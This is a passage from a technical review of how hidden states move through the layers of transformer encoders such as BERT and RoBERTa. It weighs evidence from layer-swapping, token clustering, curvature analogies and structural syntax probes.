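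This is some of the best evidence against small steps in BERT, though it may overstate how large the steps are. Masked positions all start from the same word vector and have to turn into different words, so ordinary tokens may move less. The score also penalises copying for any offset between two layers that moves every token by the same amount.

The success of the fitted matrices shows that a good part of what happens over several layers follows a simple rule. This does not support a flow, because a simple rule can still produce large steps, as in the quarter-turns example of the previous section.

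Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, give another reason for caution. They trained linear approximations of the attention and feed-forward computations in BERT-base, leaving out the residual addition. The approximations were mostly better near the input and output than in the middle layers. But when they put the feed-forward approximations into the model and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a specific task), the model performed about as badly as if they had removed the feed-forward computations. The linear approximations therefore missed whatever makes the feed-forward network useful.

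Decoders look much more like flows on this measure. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) studied seven decoders from the Qwen and Llama families. They used Koopman theory, which describes a non-linear system by a linear operator that acts on functions of its state. In practice, they fitted one matrix of rank 100 for each of 57 subjects, using all the layer-to-layer steps of 100 exam questions on that subject. This is a stricter test than fitting a new matrix for each pair of layers, because the same matrix has to fit every step. It comes close to testing whether the decoder behaves as if it reused a single linear layer.

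In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix predicted the next hidden state with an average relative error of 18%. It accounted for about 99% of the squared length of the states in the interior of the model, 73% at the last step, and none at the first. Continuity explains much of this success. On a sample of five subjects, simply copying the previous state gave an error of 24.5%, against 19% for the matrix. Copying is therefore a strong baseline in these decoders, whereas in BERT-large it is useless at most depths. The two studies used different scores and looked at different tokens, but these differences probably don't explain such a large contrast. The contrast is consistent with the difference in design, since modern decoders, like ModernBERT, do not normalize the running sum between layers. These studies don't establish whether ModernBERT also takes small steps.

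### Similarity between layers

*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) uses centred kernel alignment to measure a looser kind of similarity between layers. This method compares how a set of inputs are arranged relative to each other at two layers. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling all the states at one layer doesn't change it. If each layer of a model applied the same 90° rotation to all its hidden states, every pair of layers would score 1. A high score is therefore compatible with large steps and sharp turns.

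Researchers compared the start marker's hidden state across layers in RoBERTa-base, ALBERT-large and ELECTRA-base, an encoder trained to spot replaced words. In ALBERT before fine-tuning, neighbouring layers were very similar, and similarity fell gradually with the distance between layers, as it would if they followed a continuous flow.

On nearly all of twelve tasks, fine-tuning split the layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT into an early and a late group, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between them. In ALBERT fine-tuned on one task, the first group had roughly 10 layers and the second roughly 14. The break was often sharper in RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues suggest that ALBERT can't change as abruptly because its layers share weights. ELECTRA showed the pattern only faintly, on a few tasks.

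A sudden break is hard to reconcile with one smooth flow, but the long stretches before and after it do fit slow movement. The late layers add little to the result. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether reviews were positive, removing the top four layers without further training lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.5%. Skipping any one layer often made little difference, except for the first, whose removal severely hurt performance on some tasks. This evidence all concerns a single special token, and for RoBERTa it comes mostly from fine-tuned models, so it doesn't establish how ordinary words move through RoBERTa as Facebook released it.

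### Swapping layers

When the layers closely approximate a continuous flow, swapping two neighbouring layers should hardly change the result. If one layer adds f and the next adds g, the result is x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). In the opposite order it is x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)). These differ only because the second layer acts on a state that the first has already changed, so if both steps become ten times smaller, the difference becomes about a hundred times smaller.

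Zhao and colleagues swapped layers in a BERT-base that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Swapping two adjacent layers lowered its accuracy by an average of only 2%, from a baseline of 80.14%. They then tested all 66 possible pairs. Accuracy generally fell as the swapped layers got further apart, but swapping layers 1 and 11 left it at 62%, while swapping layers 1 and 12 left it at 70%. Three more rounds of fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy. They compared the model with simpler networks and attributed its tolerance of swaps mainly to residual connections. They argued that this tolerance explains why ALBERT can reuse one layer with so little loss of performance.

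This is probably the best evidence for the flow view in BERT itself, but layers can also commute while taking large steps if neither reads what the other writes. For instance, if one layer adds to the first coordinate based on the third, and the next adds to the second coordinate based on the fourth, their order makes no difference, however large the additions. The test is also coarse. It used 983 examples, so a 2% drop is about 20 sentence pairs, and with only three possible answers, a hidden state can move a long way without changing the answer.

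Tolerance for swaps also doesn't mean that two layers do the same job. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares exchanging two layers with replacing one layer by a copy of the other. In every model it covers, exchanging disturbed the output no more than replacing did, since both layers still run after an exchange. The two tests gave clearly different results in some models, including the decoder Pythia-410M. The replacement test is more relevant to the conditions of Sander and colleagues, which require neighbouring layers to compute similar functions.

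### Do tokens in trained models gather into clusters?

The particle model predicts that the tokens of a text become more alike with each layer. Engineers call this oversmoothing and usually regard it as a defect because it erases the differences between words. BERT's training works against a complete collapse, because if every token ended at the same point, the output step would predict the same word at every position.

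Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clusters in ALBERT-xlarge. They ran one paragraph from Wikipedia through the model and plotted the cosine between every pair of tokens at different layers. More and more of the cosines approached 1 by layer 24, and the effect grew stronger when they applied the same layer up to 48 times. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single text and the encoder closest to the theory.

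In 2026, *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* reported a broader test. It covered BERT, two sizes of ALBERT and four sizes of GPT-2 (a decoder), with eight passages of English, French, code and mathematics, plus a control text that consisted only of full stops. ALBERT-base and GPT-2 Large also ran with random weights. One of the measures was the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9:

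| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, usual 12 layers | trained | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base, extended depth | trained | about 1 |
| ALBERT-base | random | 1 by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 layers | trained | below 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Small (decoder) | trained | 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL (decoders) | trained | 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large (decoder) | random | about 0.75 |

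The random models cluster faster and more completely than the trained ones, so the tendency to collapse comes from the architecture, and training weakens it. At its designed depth, trained ALBERT-base has hardly begun to collapse.

The test also finds clusters in BERT, as in every other model. This is weak support because the clustering method counts any two tokens that are close together as a cluster, and a text of several hundred tokens is bound to contain some such pairs. The test also had no random-weight control for BERT, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. Padding tokens, which fill up short inputs, can also distort measurements of BERT. When Zhao and colleagues compared 1,000 random pairs of tokens at each layer of BERT-base, padding tokens gave very different cosines from real words. Real words pointed in fairly varied directions, and an average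 that included the padding would have hidden this.

The last part of the 2026 test examined the law of motion through an "interaction energy", which is higher the more closely the tokens align. In the simplified model, this energy can only go up. With random weights it generally did rise from layer to layer, but in every experiment with trained weights it fell at some point. Pure attraction is therefore a poor description of trained models, including encoders. The result does not rule out a continuous flow in general, since a repelling value matrix lowers the energy while the tokens still move continuously.

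## The view that context bends a word's path

Di Sipio and colleagues (November 2025) expect pronounced bends in a token's path through the layers and treat them as their main evidence, whereas a smooth flow should produce only gentle bends. They compare a token to a ray of light and its context to a mass. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a mass curves spacetime, which bends the path of light passing nearby. If context curves the space of hidden states in a similar way, the path of "bank" through the layers should bend, and adding "river" to the sentence should change the bend.

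### Attention as a transport rule

The geometry of curved surfaces starts from a metric, a rule that gives the distance between neighbouring points. A connection is a rule for carrying an arrow from one point to another while keeping its direction as constant as the surface allows. A geodesic, such as the equator on a globe, is a path that always goes straight ahead under that rule.

Di Sipio and colleagues find a counterpart for each of these in the transformer. Their metric is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, gᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ. Their connection is attention, which carries token j's vector to token i. Each layer is one tick of time, and the update is

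xᵢ(l+1) = xᵢ(l) + W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ(l)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, W_V is the value matrix, and W_O is the matrix that combines the heads. They argue that a token under this update approximately follows a geodesic.

They also caution that their metric isn't a true one. A true metric gives the same distance from A to B as from B to A, and gives every non-zero step a positive length. Query–key scores don't guarantee either property. For example, the score might be 3 from "bank" to "river" and −1 from "river" to "bank". They therefore present their metric as a computational analogue of a true one.

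The analogy has other gaps. On a curved surface, the metric alone determines the standard connection, but attention also uses value and output matrices, which the queries and keys don't determine. The update leaves out the feed-forward network and layer normalisation, which both move the token. The paper describes trajectories as approximate geodesics in one place and defines curvature as departure from geodesic motion in another, so it is unclear which pattern would count against the theory.

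The experiments measure turning angles and the length-to-chord ratio R with ordinary dot products and straight-line distances, not with the query–key metric. A path can bend in this sense even in a flat space. Di Sipio and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the curvature directly, and they call both measures proxies.

### Counting the bends

As an illustration, they mapped the turning angles in BERT-base for their paragraph about a library. The path of "to" bent most sharply. "Books", "parents" and "filled" also bent sharply, while "the", "is" and "of" took straighter paths. It's hard to see a pattern, since small grammatical words are at both extremes and the map has no random baseline.

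In the main experiment, Di Sipio and colleagues ran 100 English sentences through each model, picked one noun or verb at random from each sentence, and followed it from the input to the last layer. They counted flat angles (below 80°, so some are nearly right angles) and sharp ones (above 100°), and compared the results with their null model of steps in random directions. For the four models below, the null model produced almost no angles of either kind.

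| | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles measured | 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Below 80° | 25 | 123 | 527 | 563 |
| Above 100° | 20 | 53 | 106 | 23 |
| Average R | 5.29 | 6.03 | 10.07 | 5.05 |
| Average R, random directions | 3.42 | 3.24 | 4.72 | 4.62 |

In BERT-base, only 45 of the 1,100 angles, or 4%, fall outside 80° to 100°. For the other 96%, the cosine between successive steps lies between −0.17 and 0.17, so the direction of one step gives almost no information about the direction of the next. BERT-base therefore seems poorly described by the "purposefully directed paths" that Di Sipio and colleagues infer from the excess of flat and sharp angles.

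It fits the large models better. About a quarter of their angles fall outside the range (28% in BERT-large and 25% in RoBERTa-large), mostly on the straight side. RoBERTa-base is in between, with 16%.

The researchers repeated the measurement on all 123 words in the opening paragraph of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. R hardly changed in the large models and rose somewhat in the base ones, to 5.63 in BERT and 6.78 in RoBERTa. The share of unusual angles in BERT-base tripled to 12%. The longer context might explain this, but the paragraph also includes articles and prepositions, which the first experiment left out.

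The differences from the random baseline are statistically significant for all four models, in both the angle counts and R. One table caption mistakenly extends this to every model in the study, but the small version of DeBERTa, another encoder, had an R slightly below its baseline in the sentence experiment (p = 1.00).

R is more informative than the counts here because it reflects every pair of steps. Suppose for simplicity that the 12 steps in BERT-base are equally long. An R of 5.29 then requires an average cosine of only −0.05 over all 66 pairs, an angle of 93°. This slight tendency to cancel is far too small to show up in the counts, but its effect accumulates over all the pairs. If only neighbouring steps cancelled, the average angle between them would have to be about 108°, and most of these angles would count as sharp. Very few do, so over a third of the cancellation must come from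 steps that are further apart.

The large models have both flat angles and a high R, even though steps that agree in direction lengthen the chord and so lower R. BERT-large has 527 flat angles, yet its R is more than twice its baseline. Its tokens must therefore keep roughly the same direction for a few layers at a time and later undo much of that movement, perhaps because masked-word training pulls late layers back towards the identity of the word. RoBERTa-large shows much less of this return, and its R is only 9% above the baseline.

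Decoders appear to follow straighter paths. Pandey and colleagues report average turning angles of 15° to 18° for prompts that differ only in wording, and 41° to 48° for reasoning and analogy prompts. But these angles come from states averaged over a whole prompt, so they can't be fairly compared with the angles for single words in BERT.

### A random walk that stays on a sphere

The random trajectories in the null model can move arbitrarily far from their starting points, but layer normalisation confines BERT's hidden states. *Traveling Words* (2023) describes the surface they lie on, before the learned scales and offsets are applied, as a sphere within the hyperplane perpendicular to the vector (1, 1, …, 1). A path on a sphere has to turn back on itself to some extent, whatever the sentence is about.

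A random walk on a sphere of radius 1 illustrates how large this effect could be. Each new state has cosine c with the one before and is otherwise random, so it keeps a fraction c of the old direction and adds a random part at right angles to it. In many dimensions, states k layers apart therefore have a cosine very close to cᵏ.

For two states of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine. Each step thus has length √(2 − 2c), and the chord after N steps has length √(2 − 2cᴺ). Dividing the length of the path by the chord gives

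R = N √((1 − c) / (1 − cᴺ))

The turning angle follows from three successive states. The dot product of the two steps between them is

(x₁ − x₀) · (x₂ − x₁) = c − 1 − c² + c = −(1 − c)²

Dividing by the squared step length, 2(1 − c), gives

cos θ = −(1 − c) / 2

With c = 0.82 and N = 12, the walk has an R of about 5.3 and a typical turning angle of 95°. BERT-base has an R of 5.29, and nearly all its angles are between 80° and 100°. Steps k layers apart in the walk have a cosine of −cᵏ⁻¹(1 − c)/2, so steps further apart also cancel, and the walk reproduces the weak but widespread cancellation that BERT-base's R requires. An R well above the free baseline is therefore not evidence of a meaningful bend in BERT-base.

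Choosing c to match R makes the match in R automatic, so the angles are the real test. The spread of the random directions determines how many angles should fall below 80° or above 100°. The measured counts are in brackets:

| | c | R | Typical angle | Below 80° | Above 100° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.82 | 5.3 | 95° | 0 (25) | 6 (20) |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.76 | 6.0 | 97° | 0 (123) | 50 (53) |
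| BERT-large | 0.82 | 10.2 | 95° | 0 (527) | 4 (106) |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.995 | 5.0 | 90° | 0 (563) | 0 (23) |

The confined walk never produces flat angles, so it misses 25 of the 1,100 angles in BERT-base, a tolerable error for such a crude model. It misses over 500 in each of the large models. Their paths therefore tend to continue in the same direction, which neither kind of random walk explains. The close match for sharp angles in RoBERTa-base may be luck, because the formula assumes equal steps and that model's steps are noticeably unequal.

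The learned scales and offsets also make the real surface less regular than a sphere. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found that a few coordinates in both BERT and RoBERTa have consistently large values, and traced them to position vectors and layer normalisation. No single value of c is realistic for every layer. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) compared the hidden states of different layers in BERT-large and two Llama decoders, and suggested that a model's beginning, middle and final layers may occupy distinct spaces.

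A change of offset from one layer to the next moves all tokens in the same way. If two of these shared movements pointed in the same direction, they would produce a flat angle for almost every word, regardless of context. The published counts pool all the layers, so they can't rule this out for the large models. Subtracting each layer's mean before measuring the angles would help settle whether this happens.

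The null model also fails to account for anisotropy, although Di Sipio and colleagues write that it does. It keeps the step lengths but draws directions evenly from all 768 dimensions. Random steps that varied mainly along about 140 directions would put about 4% of angles outside the range from 80° to 100°, split evenly between the two sides. BERT-base has about the same share, split nearly evenly. However, this anisotropy alone would leave R near 3.5, and it wouldn't explain why the unusual angles in the large models are mostly flat.

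### How much attention takes from the context

Even a genuine bend might not come from the other words in the sentence. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a token's vector after attention comes from elsewhere. They split the output of attention, the residual addition and the normalisation that follows into an exact sum. One part comes from the other tokens, and another preserves the token's own vector. (They ignored the constant offset.) Their mixing ratio is

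r = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖preserved part‖)

On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the ratio averaged 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base. It ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base and was relatively high for masked positions in the middle and later layers. BERT-large averaged about 15%.

The result depends heavily on which parts of the layer the measure includes. If we measure only attention weights, 97% of BERT-base's mixing comes from other tokens. Measuring the vectors that attention moves lowers this to 85%, and including the residual connection and normalisation lowers it to 19%. Using only attention weights is therefore likely to exaggerate the influence of context on each layer.

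A mixing ratio of 19% means that the context part is roughly a quarter as long as the preserved part. It doesn't mean that context supplies 19% of each step, because the preserved part includes the state that the residual connection passes on unchanged, which doesn't move the token. Context could still supply a large share of the movement. The feed-forward network then adds its own movement, which neither the mixing ratio nor the transport equation covers. It works on each token separately, so any bend it causes is not transport between words, although its input already contains information from the context.

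### The "river bank" test

The other experiment by Di Sipio and colleagues addresses context directly. It takes its design from the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers compared the apparent positions of stars near the Sun with their usual positions. The ambiguous word "bank" plays the part of the starlight and "river" that of the Sun. Each of 50 sentence triples follows this pattern:

- With the clue: "They went to the river bank yesterday."
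- Without it: "They went to the bank yesterday."
- Control: "They went to the river bank."

They followed the ambiguous word in each sentence through all the layers and compared the paths. One measure was the average distance between two paths over all layers. Another compared how the paths bend. It takes the change between consecutive steps in each path, Δ(l+1) − Δ(l), and averages 1 minus the cosine between corresponding changes in the two paths. A value of 0 means identical bending, and 1 means unrelated bending.

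| | Distance, "river" removed | Distance, control | Bending, "river" removed | Bending, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.22 | 4.47 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa-base | 7.53 | 2.50 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large | 12.52 | 5.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.31 | 4.52 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Removing "river" changed both the position and the bending of the path far more than the control did. The change in bending means that the influence of "river" must vary from layer to layer. If "river" added the same vector to "bank" at every layer, the distance would grow, but the changes between steps would stay the same and the bending measure would be 0.

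The turning angles differed much less. In BERT-base, the average gap between the two paths was 0.05 when "river" was removed and 0.02 in the control. If these are radians, the larger gap is about 3°. Two unrelated random walks in 768 dimensions would differ by about 2.3° because their angles scatter around 90°. Context evidently changes where a path turns far more clearly than how sharply.

Di Sipio and colleagues also compared the sentence without "river" to the control. For BERT, this third comparison gave the largest differences, and they conclude that removing the clue alters the path more than adding it. This doesn't follow, because their measures are symmetric and give the same number whether "river" is added or removed. The sentences in this comparison differ by two words instead of one, which is enough to explain the larger gap.

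A more serious flaw in the design is that deleting "river" moves "bank" one place to the left, while deleting "yesterday" leaves it where it was. BERT and RoBERTa add a different learned vector at each position, so some of the difference between the paths in the first comparison exists before any layer has run. In the control, both paths start from the same input vector.

Position can matter in models of this kind. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) numbered the words of each sentence as if it began 100 or more places later, without changing the words themselves. Most of the models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. RoBERTa was the exception, and the study did not include BERT. When the researchers fine-tuned models with one range of positions and tested them with another, RoBERTa's performance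 dropped too.

Still, a shift of one position is tiny compared with a shift of 100. The contrast between removing "river" and the control is also at least as strong in RoBERTa as in BERT, even though RoBERTa handled shifted positions best. Position therefore probably accounts for only part of the effect, but determining how much would require a better control.

Grammar is another possible explanation. "River" belongs to the same phrase as "bank", while "yesterday" modifies "went". Removing any word attached to "bank" might have a large effect, whether or not that word helps to settle the meaning. Replacing "river" with a word such as "local" would be a better test, because it keeps both the position and the grammatical role. Using ModernBERT would also avoid much of the position problem, because it adds no position vector to the input, but the changed distances between "bank" and the words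 before "river" would still affect its attention.

Pandey and colleagues found a similar separation in decoders. They placed 15 ambiguous words in two contexts each, and the paths moved apart with depth, by a factor of up to 5.6 at the final layer. Unambiguous words showed no such separation.

Encoders are designed to make a word's vector depend on its context, so we should expect "river" to affect "bank". It is harder to show that this effect requires a curved space, because a force that varies from layer to layer can also bend a path in flat space. The 1919 eclipse was a useful test of Einstein's theory because Newton's could also predict a deflection of starlight, but only half as large. The "river bank" experiment doesn't test curved space against a rival prediction in this way. It supports the claim that context redirects tokens, but it can't distinguish a curved space from ordinary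 vector addition.

### Whether Riemannian geometry carries usable information

Another way to test the geometric view is to check whether tools for curved spaces extract information that ordinary averaging misses. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (Konior, Quemy and colleagues, 2026) does this with hidden states from layer 9 of BERT-base. It does not study trajectories across layers, and its metric does not involve queries and keys.

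They trained a small neural network to compress each 768-number hidden state to 64 numbers from which they could reconstruct the original. At each token v they computed the network's Jacobian J, a table of how fast each of the 64 outputs changes with each of the 768 inputs. They turned this into a 64-by-64 matrix,

g(v) = (J Jᵀ + εI)⁻¹

where ε is a tiny constant and I is the identity matrix. This matrix is symmetric and positive-definite, unlike the query–key scores. It describes how the small network stretches space around the token. Strictly, as they point out, it isn't the pullback of a metric that its usual name suggests.

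To represent a sentence, they averaged its tokens' matrices with a method suited to the curved space of such matrices. The average is the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to the tokens' matrices, where distance depends on ratios instead of differences. For single positive numbers, this method would average 1 and 100 to 10 instead of 50.5. They then trained a linear classifier on the results and compared it with one trained on ordinary averages of the hidden states.

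The scores below are AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical, CREAK whether a commonsense statement is true, and RTE whether one text follows from another.

| | CoLA | CREAK | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of hidden states | 0.731 | 0.646 | 0.591 |
| Geometric average, trained network | 0.782 | 0.685 | 0.632 |
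| Geometric average, same network with random weights | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.615 |
| Geometric average, simpler random network | 0.692 | 0.621 | 0.583 |
| Ordinary average of the trained network's outputs | 0.754 | 0.664 | 0.630 |

The geometric average does better than the ordinary one on all three tasks. But over half of the gain also appears in a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything about the shape of BERT's space. Konior and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the geometric averaging. They explain that even in a random network, the Jacobian varies with the token's position, so the matrices contain information about where the tokens are.

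Their other results make it doubtful that the geometric averaging produced the gain. With a simpler random network, the same geometric method did worse than ordinary averaging on every task. An ordinary average of the trained network's outputs, with no metric, scored within 0.002 of the full method on RTE and achieved nearly half the gain on the other two tasks.

The main result also seems to depend on how the classifier handles the features. An additional test used the same classifier for the geometric features and the ordinary averages, with every feature rescaled to a standard range. The geometric advantage shrank to 0.009 on CoLA and 0.001 on RTE, neither statistically significant, and became a loss of 0.031 on CREAK. The main result is therefore weak evidence that BERT's space is curved.

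Konior and colleagues also looked for a smooth surface of definite dimension in the layer-9 states but did not find one. One standard estimate of dimension fell from 14.2 to 10.3 as they added tokens. Another, which fits flat patches to groups of neighbours, rose from 17 to 69 as the groups grew. The second method correctly gave 2 every time on an artificial doughnut-shaped surface in the same 768-dimensional space.

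They nevertheless tried restricting their metric to an estimated 16-dimensional surface. On CoLA, this scored 0.776, compared with 0.783 without the restriction and 0.784 with a random set of 16 directions, so the estimated surface did not help. They interpret their findings as supporting structure that resembles a smooth surface only locally. Even that is hard to confirm, because the estimated dimension depends on the size of the neighbourhood.

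## The view that sentence structure is laid out as a tree

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) compares the words of a sentence with each other at a single layer, whereas the flow and context views follow one word from layer to layer. The paper found a projection of BERT's hidden states in which grammatically related words lie close together, so that each sentence roughly forms a tree.

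### Dependency trees

In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on another word, called its head. In "She gave him old books", the root is the verb "gave". "She", "him" and "books" depend on "gave" as its subject, indirect object and direct object, and "old" depends on "books". Four links, called edges, therefore connect the five words.

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path that joins them. "Old" is one edge from "books", two from "gave" and three from "him", although "him" is next to it in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because an edge joins two words exactly when the distance between them is 1.

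Hewitt's explainer *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates why a language model might benefit from information about a sentence's tree structure. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef, not the store, was out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one edge from "was", while "store" is four edges away.

### The structural probe

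A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, while the language model itself stays fixed. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of words i and j, and d(i, j) is their tree distance. If B has k rows, it turns each hidden state into k numbers. The hypothesis is strict, since it requires one projection to give the right distance for every pair of words in every sentence, including pairs with no direct link.

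Training looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where s runs over the training sentences and |s| is the number of words in s. If the probe gives "him" and "old" a squared distance of 2.4 instead of 3, the pair adds 0.6 to the inner sum. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have far more pairs, from dominating.

The sentences and their trees came from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated for grammar. If BERT splits a word into several tokens, the probe uses the average of their hidden states.

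To test the probe on a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning computed the distance between every pair of words and drew the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that joins all the words with the smallest total length. Their main score is the percentage of true edges that this tree contains, ignoring edge direction and punctuation. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 if the probe puts all the distances in the right order.

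| | Edges recovered | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, averaged over nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained network | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
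| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

ELMo is an older model that reads text with a recurrent network instead of a transformer. A baseline that links each word to the next recovers almost half of the edges, because many English words depend on a neighbour. The untrained network is a harder baseline to beat. It mixes information between words as ELMo does, but with random weights, so the 17 points between it and ELMo must come from training. The experiment did not include an untrained BERT for the same comparison.

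Each edge in the tree runs from a head to its dependent, but distances alone don't show this direction. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained another matrix so that the squared length of a word's projected vector matches its depth, the number of edges between it and the root. The shallower of two linked words is then the head. In BERT-large, the word with the shortest vector was the true root in about 90% of sentences.

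Syntax trees take up a small part of the hidden-state space. Increasing the probe's rank, k, beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain, although the hidden states of BERT-large have 1,024 dimensions.

Most of the dispute about these results is over how much of the tree is in BERT and how much the probe contributes. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) reports that an ordinary parser with as few parameters as the probe recovers 11.1 percentage points more of the edges in English. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) presents evidence that probes also rely on patterns in word meaning.

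### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked considerably better than plain distance but did not explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical explanation, which starts from the fact that plain distances can't reproduce most trees.

The verb "gave" has three dependents, "she", "him" and "books". To match the tree, each must be at distance 1 from "gave" and at distance 2 from the other two. "She" and "him" can meet these requirements only if "gave" lies halfway between them on a straight line, and the same holds for "she" and "books". "Him" and "books" must then both lie directly opposite "she", at distance 1 from "gave", which makes them the same point, but they should be 2 apart. Plain distances can reproduce only trees that are chains without branches.

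Squared distances avoid the problem. Put "gave" at the origin and give each of its dependents its own axis, at right angles to the others. "She" at (1, 0, 0) and "him" at (0, 1, 0) are √2 apart, so their squared distance is 2, as the tree requires. "Old" then needs a fourth axis, which starts from "books":

| Word | Position | Tree distance from "old" | Squared distance from "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
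| gave | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| she | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| him | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| books | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| old | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Coenen and colleagues proved that any tree with n nodes has what they call a Pythagorean embedding in n − 1 dimensions, in which the squared distance between two nodes equals their distance in the tree. The root is at the origin, and every other node is one unit from its parent along an axis that no other edge uses. The path between two nodes m edges apart then consists of m unit steps at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between them is m.

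Coenen and colleagues also proved that no power below 2 works for every tree. Suppose we want ‖x − y‖ᵖ to equal the tree distance, and consider a root with k children, each at distance 1 from it. However we spread the children out, some pair has a squared distance of at most 2 + 2/(k − 1). This limit falls towards 2 as k grows, but a power below 2 requires the squared distance between every pair to be a fixed number greater than 2. For p = 1.5, that number is about 2.52, but with five children some pair has a squared distance of at most 2.5. Powers above 2 work for every tree, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

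The theorem may also explain why 64 dimensions are enough. An exact Pythagorean embedding of a 50-word sentence needs 49 dimensions, because its 49 edges are all perpendicular to one another. Hewitt and Manning's distance correlations cover sentences of 5 to 50 words. They noted "with curiosity" that ELMo and both sizes of BERT needed roughly the same number of dimensions, which is less surprising if sentence length sets that number.

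A neural network would have difficulty reserving a fresh axis for every edge of every sentence. Coenen and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In their random version, each word's position is its head's position plus a random vector whose d coordinates each have variance 1/d. Placing a word then takes only local information, the position of its head. The squared distance between words m edges apart averages m, and its standard deviation is m√(2/d). (The formula printed in the paper, √(m/2k), is different and leaves k undefined.)

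In 1,024 dimensions, a tree distance of 4 would be 4 ± 0.18. In 64 dimensions, it would be 4 ± 0.71, and a single edge would be 1 ± 0.18. So a random tree in 64 dimensions would still separate most linked words from unlinked ones, but it would represent longer distances less precisely. These results do not establish that BERT constructs its trees this way.

### How far BERT departs from the ideal

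Coenen and colleagues projected hidden states from layer 16 of BERT-large with Hewitt and Manning's matrix and measured the squared length of each dependency edge. In a Pythagorean embedding, every edge would have a squared length of 1. The average they measured depended on the grammatical relation. It was about 1.2 for verb particles ("gave up") and adverbial clauses ("left because it rained"), and about 2.5 for passive auxiliaries ("was eaten") and fixed expressions of several words. The researchers suggest that BERT's representation of grammar has a quantitative side that traditional dependency trees lack.

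The training objective could explain why the averages are all above 1. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words but only 19 edges, so 90% of the pairs the probe has to fit are more than one edge apart. A matrix that gets those longer distances right can make the edges too long while adding little to the training loss. This wouldn't explain why some relations have edges twice as long as others.

The probe can get an edge right even when the edge is long. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, found that passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions were among the relations that a probe on BERT-base recovered best, and adverbial clauses among the worst. The spanning tree depends only on which distances are smaller than others. If "was" is closer to "eaten" than to any other word, the edge between them is part of the tree,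 whatever its length.

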